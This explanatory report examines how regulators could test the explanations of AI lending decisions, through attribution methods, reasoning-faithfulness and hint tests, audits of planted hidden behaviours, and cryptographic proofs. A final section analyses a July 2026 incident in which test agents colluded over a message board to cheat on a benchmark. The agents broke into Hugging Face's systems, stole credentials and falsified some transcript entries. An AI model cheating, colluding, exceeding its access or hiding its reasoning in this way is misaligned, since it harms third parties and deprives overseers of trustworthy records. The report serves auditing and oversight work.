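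The law could also put less emphasis on explanation and rely on evidence of good performance and a right of appeal. Colorado's law partly does this. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, a person who receives an adverse decision may request review by someone with the training and authority to change it, who must consider the primary evidence and not simply defer to the system. This could help our applicant more than a sophisticated account of the model would. However, the lender must provide the review only where it is "commercially reasonable", and the reviewer must still know the principal factors behind the output.

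An appeal is also hard to win without knowing the reasons for the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in CK's case that people cannot properly contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. Performance figures are no substitute, because knowing that a model is right 95% of the time does not help a declined applicant show that it was wrong about them.

The case for a simple model is strong for our lender, because most of the evidence in a small loan application is numbers in a bureau file, which a scorecard can handle. The agent could still collect documents and answer questions while the scorecard made the decision. If the lender can show that the agent decides substantially better than the scorecard, a regulator could reasonably let the agent make the decision, provided that its explanations pass a test.

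### A requirement the lender could pass or fail

The following draft makes all four choices. The numbers are suggestions, and a regulator could set them higher or lower.

1. Within 30 days of receiving a complete application that it declines, the lender must send the applicant up to four reasons. Each reason must state a fact about the applicant, the value the agent used, where that value came from, and the nearest value that would have led to approval once any other listed facts had also changed.
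2. An auditor must be able to rerun the decision with the logged input and the same model, instructions and credit policy. When the auditor changes all the listed facts to the values in the notice and nothing else, the agent must approve the application in at least nine of ten runs.
3. When the auditor then restores any one of those facts to its original value, the agent must decline in at least nine of ten runs.
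4. Each quarter, the auditor must test 300 declined applications chosen at random. No more than eight notices may fail.
5. If an applicant asks for a review, a loan officer with authority to reverse the decision must examine the bureau file and any new evidence, and reply with reasons within 14 days.
6. Each quarter, the lender must report its declines and reversals to the regulator, along with the effect of changing only the postcode in 2,000 past applications.
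7. The lender must keep each version of the agent in working order until the auditor has finished testing that quarter's decisions.

The original email would fail clause 2, because removing the missed payment does not produce an approval. Clause 2 requires changing all the listed facts together because more than one may be enough for a decline. If high debts and a missed payment were each disqualifying, correcting only one would change nothing, and testing them separately would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Clause 3 stops the lender from listing facts that made no difference. Both clauses allow for one stray result in ten because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain, a language model generates words partly at random and can respond differently to the same input.

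The limit of eight failures is set so that a lender with an error rate of 5% or more is unlikely to pass. If 5% of all its notices were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain eight or fewer wrong ones only about 3% of the time.

A notice could pass these tests even if the agent applied a stricter debt limit in some districts, which is why clause 6 includes a postcode test. That test would not catch every form of discrimination. According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can also serve as proxies for unfair lending, so a regulator might add those fields to the test.

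Clauses 2 and 3 would require at least 6,000 runs of the agent each quarter, and the model company would have to keep old versions available. A scorecard always gives the same result for the same input, so a lender using one could do these checks in seconds with a spreadsheet. The draft does not ban complex models, but a lender that chooses one would have to pay for the extra testing.

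## How can anyone check that an explanation is faithful to the model?

The draft rule for the lender tests a notice by changing the facts it lists and running the agent again. The most common explanation software instead gives each factor a number for its share of the result. A regulator who accepts such numbers as reasons needs to know what they measure. What they measure is easiest to see with a scoring model, which turns a fixed list of facts about an applicant into one score.

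### Dividing a score among the factors

The best-known method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are the factors, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline, which is the score of some person or group chosen for comparison. The method starts with the baseline's facts, replaces them with the applicant's one at a time, and averages the effect of each replacement over every possible order:

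φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

φ_j is the value for factor j, n is the number of factors, and the sum covers every set S of factors that leaves out j. v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j.

Suppose our lender has a scoring model with only two factors, and it gives these approval scores:

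| Income | Debts | Approval score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.50 |
| Applicant's | Baseline | 0.30 |
| Baseline | Applicant's | 0.40 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 0.10 |

With two factors there are two orders, and each has a weight of one half:

Income: ½ (0.30 − 0.50) + ½ (0.10 − 0.40) = −0.25

Debts: ½ (0.40 − 0.50) + ½ (0.10 − 0.30) = −0.15

The two values add up to −0.40, which is the whole fall from 0.50 to 0.10. A notice based on them would give income as the main reason.

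Now let the baseline be a person with the applicant's income and the original baseline's debts. That person scores 0.30, and swapping in the applicant's income changes nothing:

Income: ½ (0.30 − 0.30) + ½ (0.10 − 0.10) = 0

Debts: ½ (0.10 − 0.30) + ½ (0.10 − 0.30) = −0.20

The notice now gives debts as the only reason and no longer mentions income, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why the applicant scored lower than the original baseline, and the second explains why they scored lower than someone with the same income. But a lender that could choose the baseline after the decision could also choose which reason the notice gives.

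A rule that accepts Shapley values therefore has to specify both the method and the baseline in advance. The US interpretation of Regulation B comes close to this for scorecards by suggesting a comparison with applicants who barely passed.

### Three tests for a scoring model

The most direct test is to change the factor that the explanation names and see whether the output changes. Suppose the pass mark in the example is 0.35. Giving the applicant the baseline's income raises the score to 0.40, which is enough for approval, but giving them the baseline's debts raises it only to 0.30. Both factors had negative Shapley values, but only income would have changed the decision by itself. With a pass mark of 0.45, the applicant would need both changes.

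The altered application has to be one that could exist, so linked facts have to change together. If the file also lists repayments as a share of income, an auditor who changes the income but not that share creates a contradictory file, and the model's response to it may reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

Another test is to compare methods. LIME, the main alternative to SHAP, alters an application at random many times and fits a simple model to the results. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes measuring how far the two agree with Kendall's τ, which runs from +1 for the same ranking to −1 for the reverse. Suppose SHAP ranks income first, debts second and payment history third, while LIME puts debts ahead of income. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is not, so

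τ = (2 − 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33

Agreement between two explanation methods is only weak evidence of faithfulness, since both can share a flaw. Low agreement is more informative, because it shows that the reason in the notice depends on which software the lender chose.

The easiest test is to ask for the explanation again. LIME relies on random alterations to the input, so it can explain the same decision differently on different runs. An applicant who asks twice and gets a different main reason each time has good grounds to doubt both.

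Pathak combines several measures into a single score for explanations: how much of the prediction the leading factors account for, whether SHAP and LIME agree, and whether explanations remain stable over time. None of these involves changing a factor and rerunning the model, so a false explanation could score well. Pathak applies the score to a bank's fraud detector that was 98.46% accurate, yet on the day of an audit 23% of its decisions fell below the required quality of explanation. This is one author's account of one unnamed system, so it is weak evidence about other companies.

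Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, point out that nobody has a set of known correct explanations to compare a method's output with. They cite research in which methods ranked the same factors differently, and the choice of baseline affected how much the methods disagreed. Tests of faithfulness can also give different results depending on the baseline and the order in which the tester removes factors. A regulator would therefore have to specify the settings for both the explanation method and the test.

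### What the impossibility theorems assume

Some of this disagreement comes from limits that better software cannot remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties. A method is "complete" if its values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's average score. It is "linear" if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each factor's value depends only on that factor's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

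The researchers asked whether a user could learn from these values how the model responds when one factor changes, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. They treated this as a choice between two hypotheses. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the chance of keeping the first when that is true. The main theorem states that, in the worst case,

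specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so a user who relies on the values isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing.

In the loan example, the Shapley values came from four scores, none of them for an income slightly above the applicant's. One model's score might climb steadily from the applicant's income to the baseline's, while another's might dip before climbing. Both models could produce the same four scores and so give income the same value of −0.25, but a small pay rise would help the applicant only in the first.

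The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- the factor can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's;
- the baseline includes some values outside that range;
- the model could be any member of a flexible family, which must at least include functions built from straight-line pieces.

Neural networks normally satisfy the last assumption, but a linear scorecard does not, and these methods recover the right answer for linear models. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and a user who knows more about the model or its training may do better. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every SHAP explanation is wrong.

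Average-case results are not much more reassuring. For a family of simple one-factor formulas, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the value would mislead a user at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on standard datasets and tested how well explanation methods showed whether to raise or lower a factor and whether it mattered at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance on both. Some simpler methods, including LIME, could do better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

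They advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. This advice supports rules like clauses 2 and 3 of the lender's draft, which let the lender find its reasons by any method.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When factors are correlated, no method that ranks every pair of them can be both faithful to each model and stable across equally accurate models. For example, if income and rent usually rise together, one model could rely mainly on income and another, equally accurate, mainly on rent. A faithful ranking must put a different factor first for each model, so it can't be stable. A lender that retrains its model might therefore give the same applicant a new main reason, even if the new model is just as accurate and the lender is honest. The lender could report such factors as tied, or link every explanation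 to a named model version, which an auditor needs in the log anyway.

### When the model writes its own reasons

A language model has no short list of factors to score. It can write out its reasons, but these are also outputs of the model, so an auditor has to test them.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a reasoning trace can be unfaithful, and each needs its own test:

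- The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. A tester can add something that sways the answer and check whether the trace mentions it.
- The model may need the extra computation that writing a trace allows, although the words do not describe that computation. A tester can shorten or alter the trace and see whether the answer suffers as it should.
- The exact wording may carry information that a reader cannot see. A tester can rephrase the trace without changing its meaning and check whether performance drops.

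Anthropic used a test of the first kind in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises its design and results. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA, and inserted hints that pointed to a particular answer. There were six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a visual pattern, and an answer in the question's metadata. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had influenced it, and a faithful trace should have mentioned this. The score is

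acknowledgement rate = traces that mention the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful traces were longer on average than faithful ones, so a reader could not take detail as a sign that a trace was faithful. In another part of the study, models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

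An auditor could run the same test on our lender's agent by adding a line to an application, such as "the branch manager expects a decline". If the agent repeatedly approves the application without the line and declines it with the line, the line affected the decision, and a trace that mentions only debts would be unfaithful.

The test covers only cases in which a planted hint changed the answer, so a rate of 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of a model's reasoning is false. It also misses influences that nobody thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

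### How much do reasoning traces reveal in 2026?

Young repeated the hint test on twelve models whose weights are public. Across 498 questions and 41,832 runs, hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

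The acknowledgment rate also depended on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of the "consistency" hints and 53.9% of the "sycophancy" hints, which test whether a model goes along with a user's view. This is a bad result for our lender, because an applicant would want to know if a loan officer's casual opinion in the file had influenced the decision.

When a hint influenced the answer, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of it in about 87.5% of traces but only about 28.6% of final answers. Applicants normally receive the final answer, so testing only the traces could make the lender's notices look much more faithful than they are.

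These percentages depend partly on how the traces are classified. In related work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, some of the classifiers agreed with each other barely more often than chance. A regulator that sets a minimum rate would also have to specify the classifier.

Results for the newest commercial models are less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what the first had done, such as whether a planted change had influenced its answer, which steps it had taken, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The monitor was given only the trace, only the actions and final answer, or everything.

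Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions, so traces are still worth having. But Astra's traces revealed less than Sol's at most lengths. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of equal length, most of the gap closed as the traces got longer.

Two tests were exceptions. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the trace gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers, however, mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did. This is the opposite of Young's result, in which traces disclosed influences more often than final answers did. An auditor should therefore test the text that the applicant or the regulator will rely on, and not assume that either traces or final answers are more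 faithful.

Other developers report mixed results. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its traces remained readable. Anthropic's own audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. No leading developer publishes a full set of tests for all three kinds of unfaithfulness, and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests they do publish.

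In 2025 the main evidence was a low figure for each of two models. The 2026 evidence shows that many models do better, but rates vary widely and a new version can be worse than the one it replaces. A pass should therefore count only for the model version tested, and the lender should have to repeat the test if its supplier changes the model.

### What does access to a model's internals add?

While a language model processes text, it computes many numbers called activations. An auditor with internal access can read them, or change them and see whether the answer changes. In principle this is the most direct check on faithfulness, because the auditor can compare the stated reasons with the model's computation.

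Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tried two checks on a model that looked for security flaws in code. They first trained small programs, called probes, to tell from the model's activations whether its reasoning contained a particular step. The probes worked well, but programs that read only the text did about as well, so this result proved little. They then removed the pattern that one probe had found. The model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random pattern. This suggests that the stated step helped to produce the verdict, though the difference is barely large enough to take seriously.

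Even a faithful trace may be of little use to its reader. Li and colleagues gave three AI judges the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, and asked them to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The judges matched the human grade 42% of the time, less than the 53% they would have matched by always choosing the most common grade.

The reverse happened in another experiment, where a monitor correctly identified when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A monitoring condition should therefore state whether it requires faithful traces or a monitor that catches a particular kind of behaviour, because evidence for one does not establish the other.

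Audit exercises test internal access more broadly. Researchers train a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and investigators try to find out what it is. In a 2025 exercise, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same problem to an AI investigator with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals. The AI investigator succeeded in 13% of runs. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

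Neither result isolates the effect of internal access. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring one country's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard.

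With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The effect of adding internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From example conversations | Weaker | Roughly no change, at about 34% |
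| From documents describing it | Stronger | 3.5 percentage points lower |
| From example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 percentage points lower |

The most successful tools did not need access to the target model's internals. They had another AI model write many varied prompts, ran them all on the target and returned the results together. The best of these tools reached 58.0%, but its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest group of models (the last row of the table), where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

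Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts, and 15 of 16 with two of the prompting tools.

These figures partly measure the investigator's skill. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the internal tool highlighted concepts related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions. A stronger investigator might learn more from the same access. The planted behaviours are also artificial, and behaviours that arise naturally could be harder to find.

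A clean audit report therefore means little unless the regulator knows how reliably the auditor finds flaws. Before relying on an auditor's reports, a regulator could plant flaws in several test models and measure how many the auditor finds. If the auditor finds only half of them, its clean reports on other models may also miss flaws.

### What can an outsider establish with queries alone?

An auditor can learn a lot about a scoring model by querying it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict the outcomes of stroke patients and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump at a certain age or blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times, seeing only the model's predictions.

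Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a typical run took 16 minutes. A purpose-built script found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew what kinds to look for. Astra also wrote formulas that closely reproduced the models' predictions. For two neural networks it also had access to the weights, but this made almost no difference to the formulas' accuracy.

False alarms were the main weakness. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those existed in the model but were too small to count, while 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not there. A regulator could use such an AI auditor to decide what to investigate, but should confirm each finding on the model before acting.

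The study also shows that a faithful explanation can describe a bad rule. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unflawed models, and only 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% for pairs of factors chosen at random. If our lender's model bases a decision on a pattern that is only noise, the decision is unjustified even if the applicant gets an accurate explanation of it.

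Queries are much less conclusive for a language model. Liu and Yang's models took 25 inputs, but our lender's agent might receive any text, so an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which query access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. An outsider also can't tell from the answers alone whether they come from the model that customers use.

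Many outsiders don't see the full reasoning trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's service returned only summaries in May 2026. Anthropic's could return the full text or a summary, but some of its models returned neither by default. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may leave out a model's hesitation and changes of mind, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Testing a summary therefore measures the faithfulness of the summary rather than that of the full trace.

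Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders the raw traces and relevant details of the model's design. The design matters because some designs let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several developers gave raw traces to METR, a non-profit evaluator, during a pilot assessment in 2026.

### What would a cryptographic proof show?

A lender may refuse to reveal its scoring model to an auditor because the model is a trade secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets the auditor check how a score and its explanation were produced without seeing the model. The lender first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and fixes the model without revealing it. For each decision, the lender can then prove that the committed model produced a certain score from a certain input, and that a stated method and baseline produced the explanation. Producing such a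 proof takes far more computing than running the model.

This would stop the lender from using one model for decisions and a more presentable one for explanations, as long as the log links every real decision to the same commitment. It would also stop the lender from inventing the numbers in a notice.

But a proof covers only the calculation. In the two-factor example, the lender could prove both that income's value was −0.25 with the first baseline and that it was 0 with the second. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem would apply to both. A proof also would not show that the credit bureau's file was accurate.

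A proof could establish that a particular language model generated a particular trace from a particular input. That would settle whether someone had edited the trace, but not whether the trace describes what caused the answer.

Companies can also design explanations to mislead, so an auditor should choose the test cases and keep them secret until the test begins. The table lists claims a lender might make, with a suitable test for each.

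| Claim | Test | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| "Income lowered the score by 0.25" | Recalculate with the required method and baseline | The figure is correct for that method and baseline |
| "We declined because of your debts" | Change the debts, keep the rest of the file consistent, and rerun the decision several times | The debts made the difference for this applicant, at the values tested |
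| "Our explanations are consistent" | Repeat the request and compare methods | The reason does not depend on chance or on the choice between those methods |
| "The model ignores postcodes" | Change only the postcode in many applications | Postcodes had little or no effect in those applications, though other facts may stand in for them |
| "The trace shows what influenced the agent" | Plant hints that change the answer and count how often the trace mentions them | This model version discloses this kind of influence at the measured rate |
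| "The agent relies on its written reasoning" | Shorten or alter the trace and see whether the answer changes | The answer depends on the text, at least in the cases tested |
| "The model has no hidden objective" | Commission an audit from investigators who have already been tested on planted flaws | These investigators found nothing, and their record shows how much they tend to miss |
| "This explanation came from our approved model" | Verify a cryptographic proof against the published commitment | The committed model and stated method produced it from that input |

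## What did investigators learn from the logs of the July 2026 agent incident?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal security test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the agents ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products.

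The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often an agent on sale would do such a thing, and a monitoring condition limited to services on sale would not have covered it. The lessons about records are much more applicable to commercial services. Investigators had to reconstruct the work of hundreds of agents from logs held by several companies. Some logs were incomplete, and there was far too much text for people to read. An auditor of a large commercial service could easily face the same difficulties.

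### The test and the break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI started tens of thousands of them from 7 July and intended each one to work alone. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the target programs had no solution of the intended kind, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for each other in an internal software store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board, who left more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The research prototype powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, powered the rest.

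The damage to Hugging Face's customers was small. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

### Two reconstructions

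Working from the outside, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of these actions, or 44%, took place on 11 July. Part of the evidence came from a machine that belonged to neither company, where the agents had used a program run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine while it was stopping the intrusion, then matched them with the logs of its own platform. It was partly lucky, because without that machine it would have had only the records of its own systems.

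Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each of which recorded one agent's tool calls and full reasoning trace, and a copy of the message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share, and about 63,000 were separate messages.

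| | Hugging Face | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Main records | Agents' logs from the third party's machine, and its own platform logs | Transcripts and a copy of the message board, both from OpenAI |
| What they show best | What the agents did to Hugging Face's systems | How the agents cooperated, and the reasons they wrote down |
| Who chose the records | Hugging Face, from what it could recover | OpenAI, partly at the investigators' request |
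| Which AI model analysed them | GLM-5.2, on Hugging Face's own machines | Mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, on free credits from OpenAI |

The two accounts disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face, which had to infer it without the transcripts, believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. But the message board shows that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers about two days before the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed that it would check how they had obtained their answers. As a result, Platformer withdrew its earlier explanation in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

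A reasoning trace may not reflect an agent's actual reasons, so the agents' stated motive would be weak evidence by itself. The messages make it much stronger evidence because they show that the agents already had the answers and so had little reason to steal them. Hugging Face's logs could show which files the agents opened, but not whether they opened them to steal the answers or for the motive they stated.

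### Checking one record against another

The transcripts and the message board recorded many of the same events separately. OpenAI's harness produced the transcripts and the software store kept the messages, but OpenAI controlled both. Wijk and colleagues used the overlap to test whether OpenAI had given them everything that mattered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one.

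During the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of them to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. The selection had therefore left out most of the relevant activity, which nobody could have learned from reading the 285 transcripts.

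OpenAI then supplied a larger set, which it had selected with a simple search for any agent that used the board. This time the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of six more. They concluded that the agents in the new set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. That conclusion is reasonable even though the sample was small, because if the true share were 95%, a random sample of 100 would contain at most one untraceable message only about 4% of the time.

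Some records from different companies also matched. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents discovering that day that their credentials no longer worked. But Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from the two companies' own timelines, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so their account does not confirm those details.

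### How long it took to connect the events

The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken in, and said it did not know which model was behind the intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

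On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity on the company's research systems. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server, as well as an outside account that appeared in OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI disclosed its part the next day, but the companies made no joint announcement.

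It took nine days from the break-in to connect the two sets of records, even though both companies had useful logs and were looking for an explanation. The records shared no reference number, so the match depended on credentials, a server name and an account that happened to appear in both.

OpenAI had earlier warnings too. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the software store as a message board. They decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had failed under the load, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the message board at the time. A monitoring condition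 that required only logs and alerts would have changed little, because both existed. It would also have had to specify who must read an alert and which findings require them to stop the system.

### What the transcripts lacked

The most basic omission was the time. Each transcript had an approximate start and end, but the individual actions in it had no timestamps, and OpenAI said that it could not restore them within the available time and computing budget. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them. They looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for instance in a reply from a web server, and spaced the steps in between evenly:

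t_k = t_a + (k ÷ n) × (t_b − t_a)

Here t_a and t_b are two known times, n is the number of steps from one to the other, and k is the position of the step being dated. If an agent saw a clock at 10:00 and again 20 steps later at 10:10, the method dates its fifth step to 10:02:30, however long the earlier steps actually took.

To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were accurate to within a few minutes. Estimates this accurate can show how the attack developed over a weekend, but they may not show which of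 two agents acted first, and a dispute about responsibility can depend on that order. The estimates would have been unnecessary if the harness had recorded the time of every action.

Many transcripts were also incomplete. Some ended early, and others had lost recent activity when the agent's computing environment was reset to an earlier state. As a result, the transcripts held only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In one case, a reset removed two messages from an agent's transcript but not from the board, and the agent later remarked in its reasoning trace on messages it had no memory of sending. Agents had also falsified some entries in over 7% of the transcripts, and the cases that investigators found were all small tests.

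The board itself was a better record, but it was incomplete because agents sometimes communicated elsewhere. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that stored it, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out changes, though they thought them unlikely.

The investigators do not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. These included all eleven that the analysis had ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The transcripts recorded what each agent did, but apparently nothing recorded why a run ended. An auditor of our lender's agent would have the same problem if the harness logged every tool call but not its own decisions to start, stop or restart the agent.

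### Four hundred thousand dollars of AI analysis

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Three people could not have read them in six days, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. They estimate they used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That is roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, including the cost of processing the message board.

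The AI analysts searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to deceive people, and rated each example from 1 to 5 for importance. Other AI analysts then studied the highest-rated examples and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The reports came to well over a thousand pages and were often hard to follow. The human investigators checked what they could.

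The investigators missed some of their AI analysts' errors for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. They also could not rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents in the attack.

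Hugging Face also used AI for its analysis and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack records because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights are public. METR and Redwood ran into similar blocks until OpenAI removed them. The records were also hard to analyze. SANS's *SEC536*, a course on testing the security of AI systems, notes that agents' monologues and pieces of benchmark code that resembled malicious software were mixed into Hugging Face's 17,000 events.

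An auditor should therefore arrange in advance to use a model that will accept such records, preferably one from a different developer than the system under audit. The auditor should also test that model beforehand on records with known answers.

### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate and agreed the terms with them on 29 July. It set the period to be examined as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July onwards. The agreement listed seven questions, on topics including the models involved, the order of events and the agents' reasoning. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not query the research prototype, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

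OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version, and the rest are paraphrased. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important without the text acknowledging it, and they stated that it had not.

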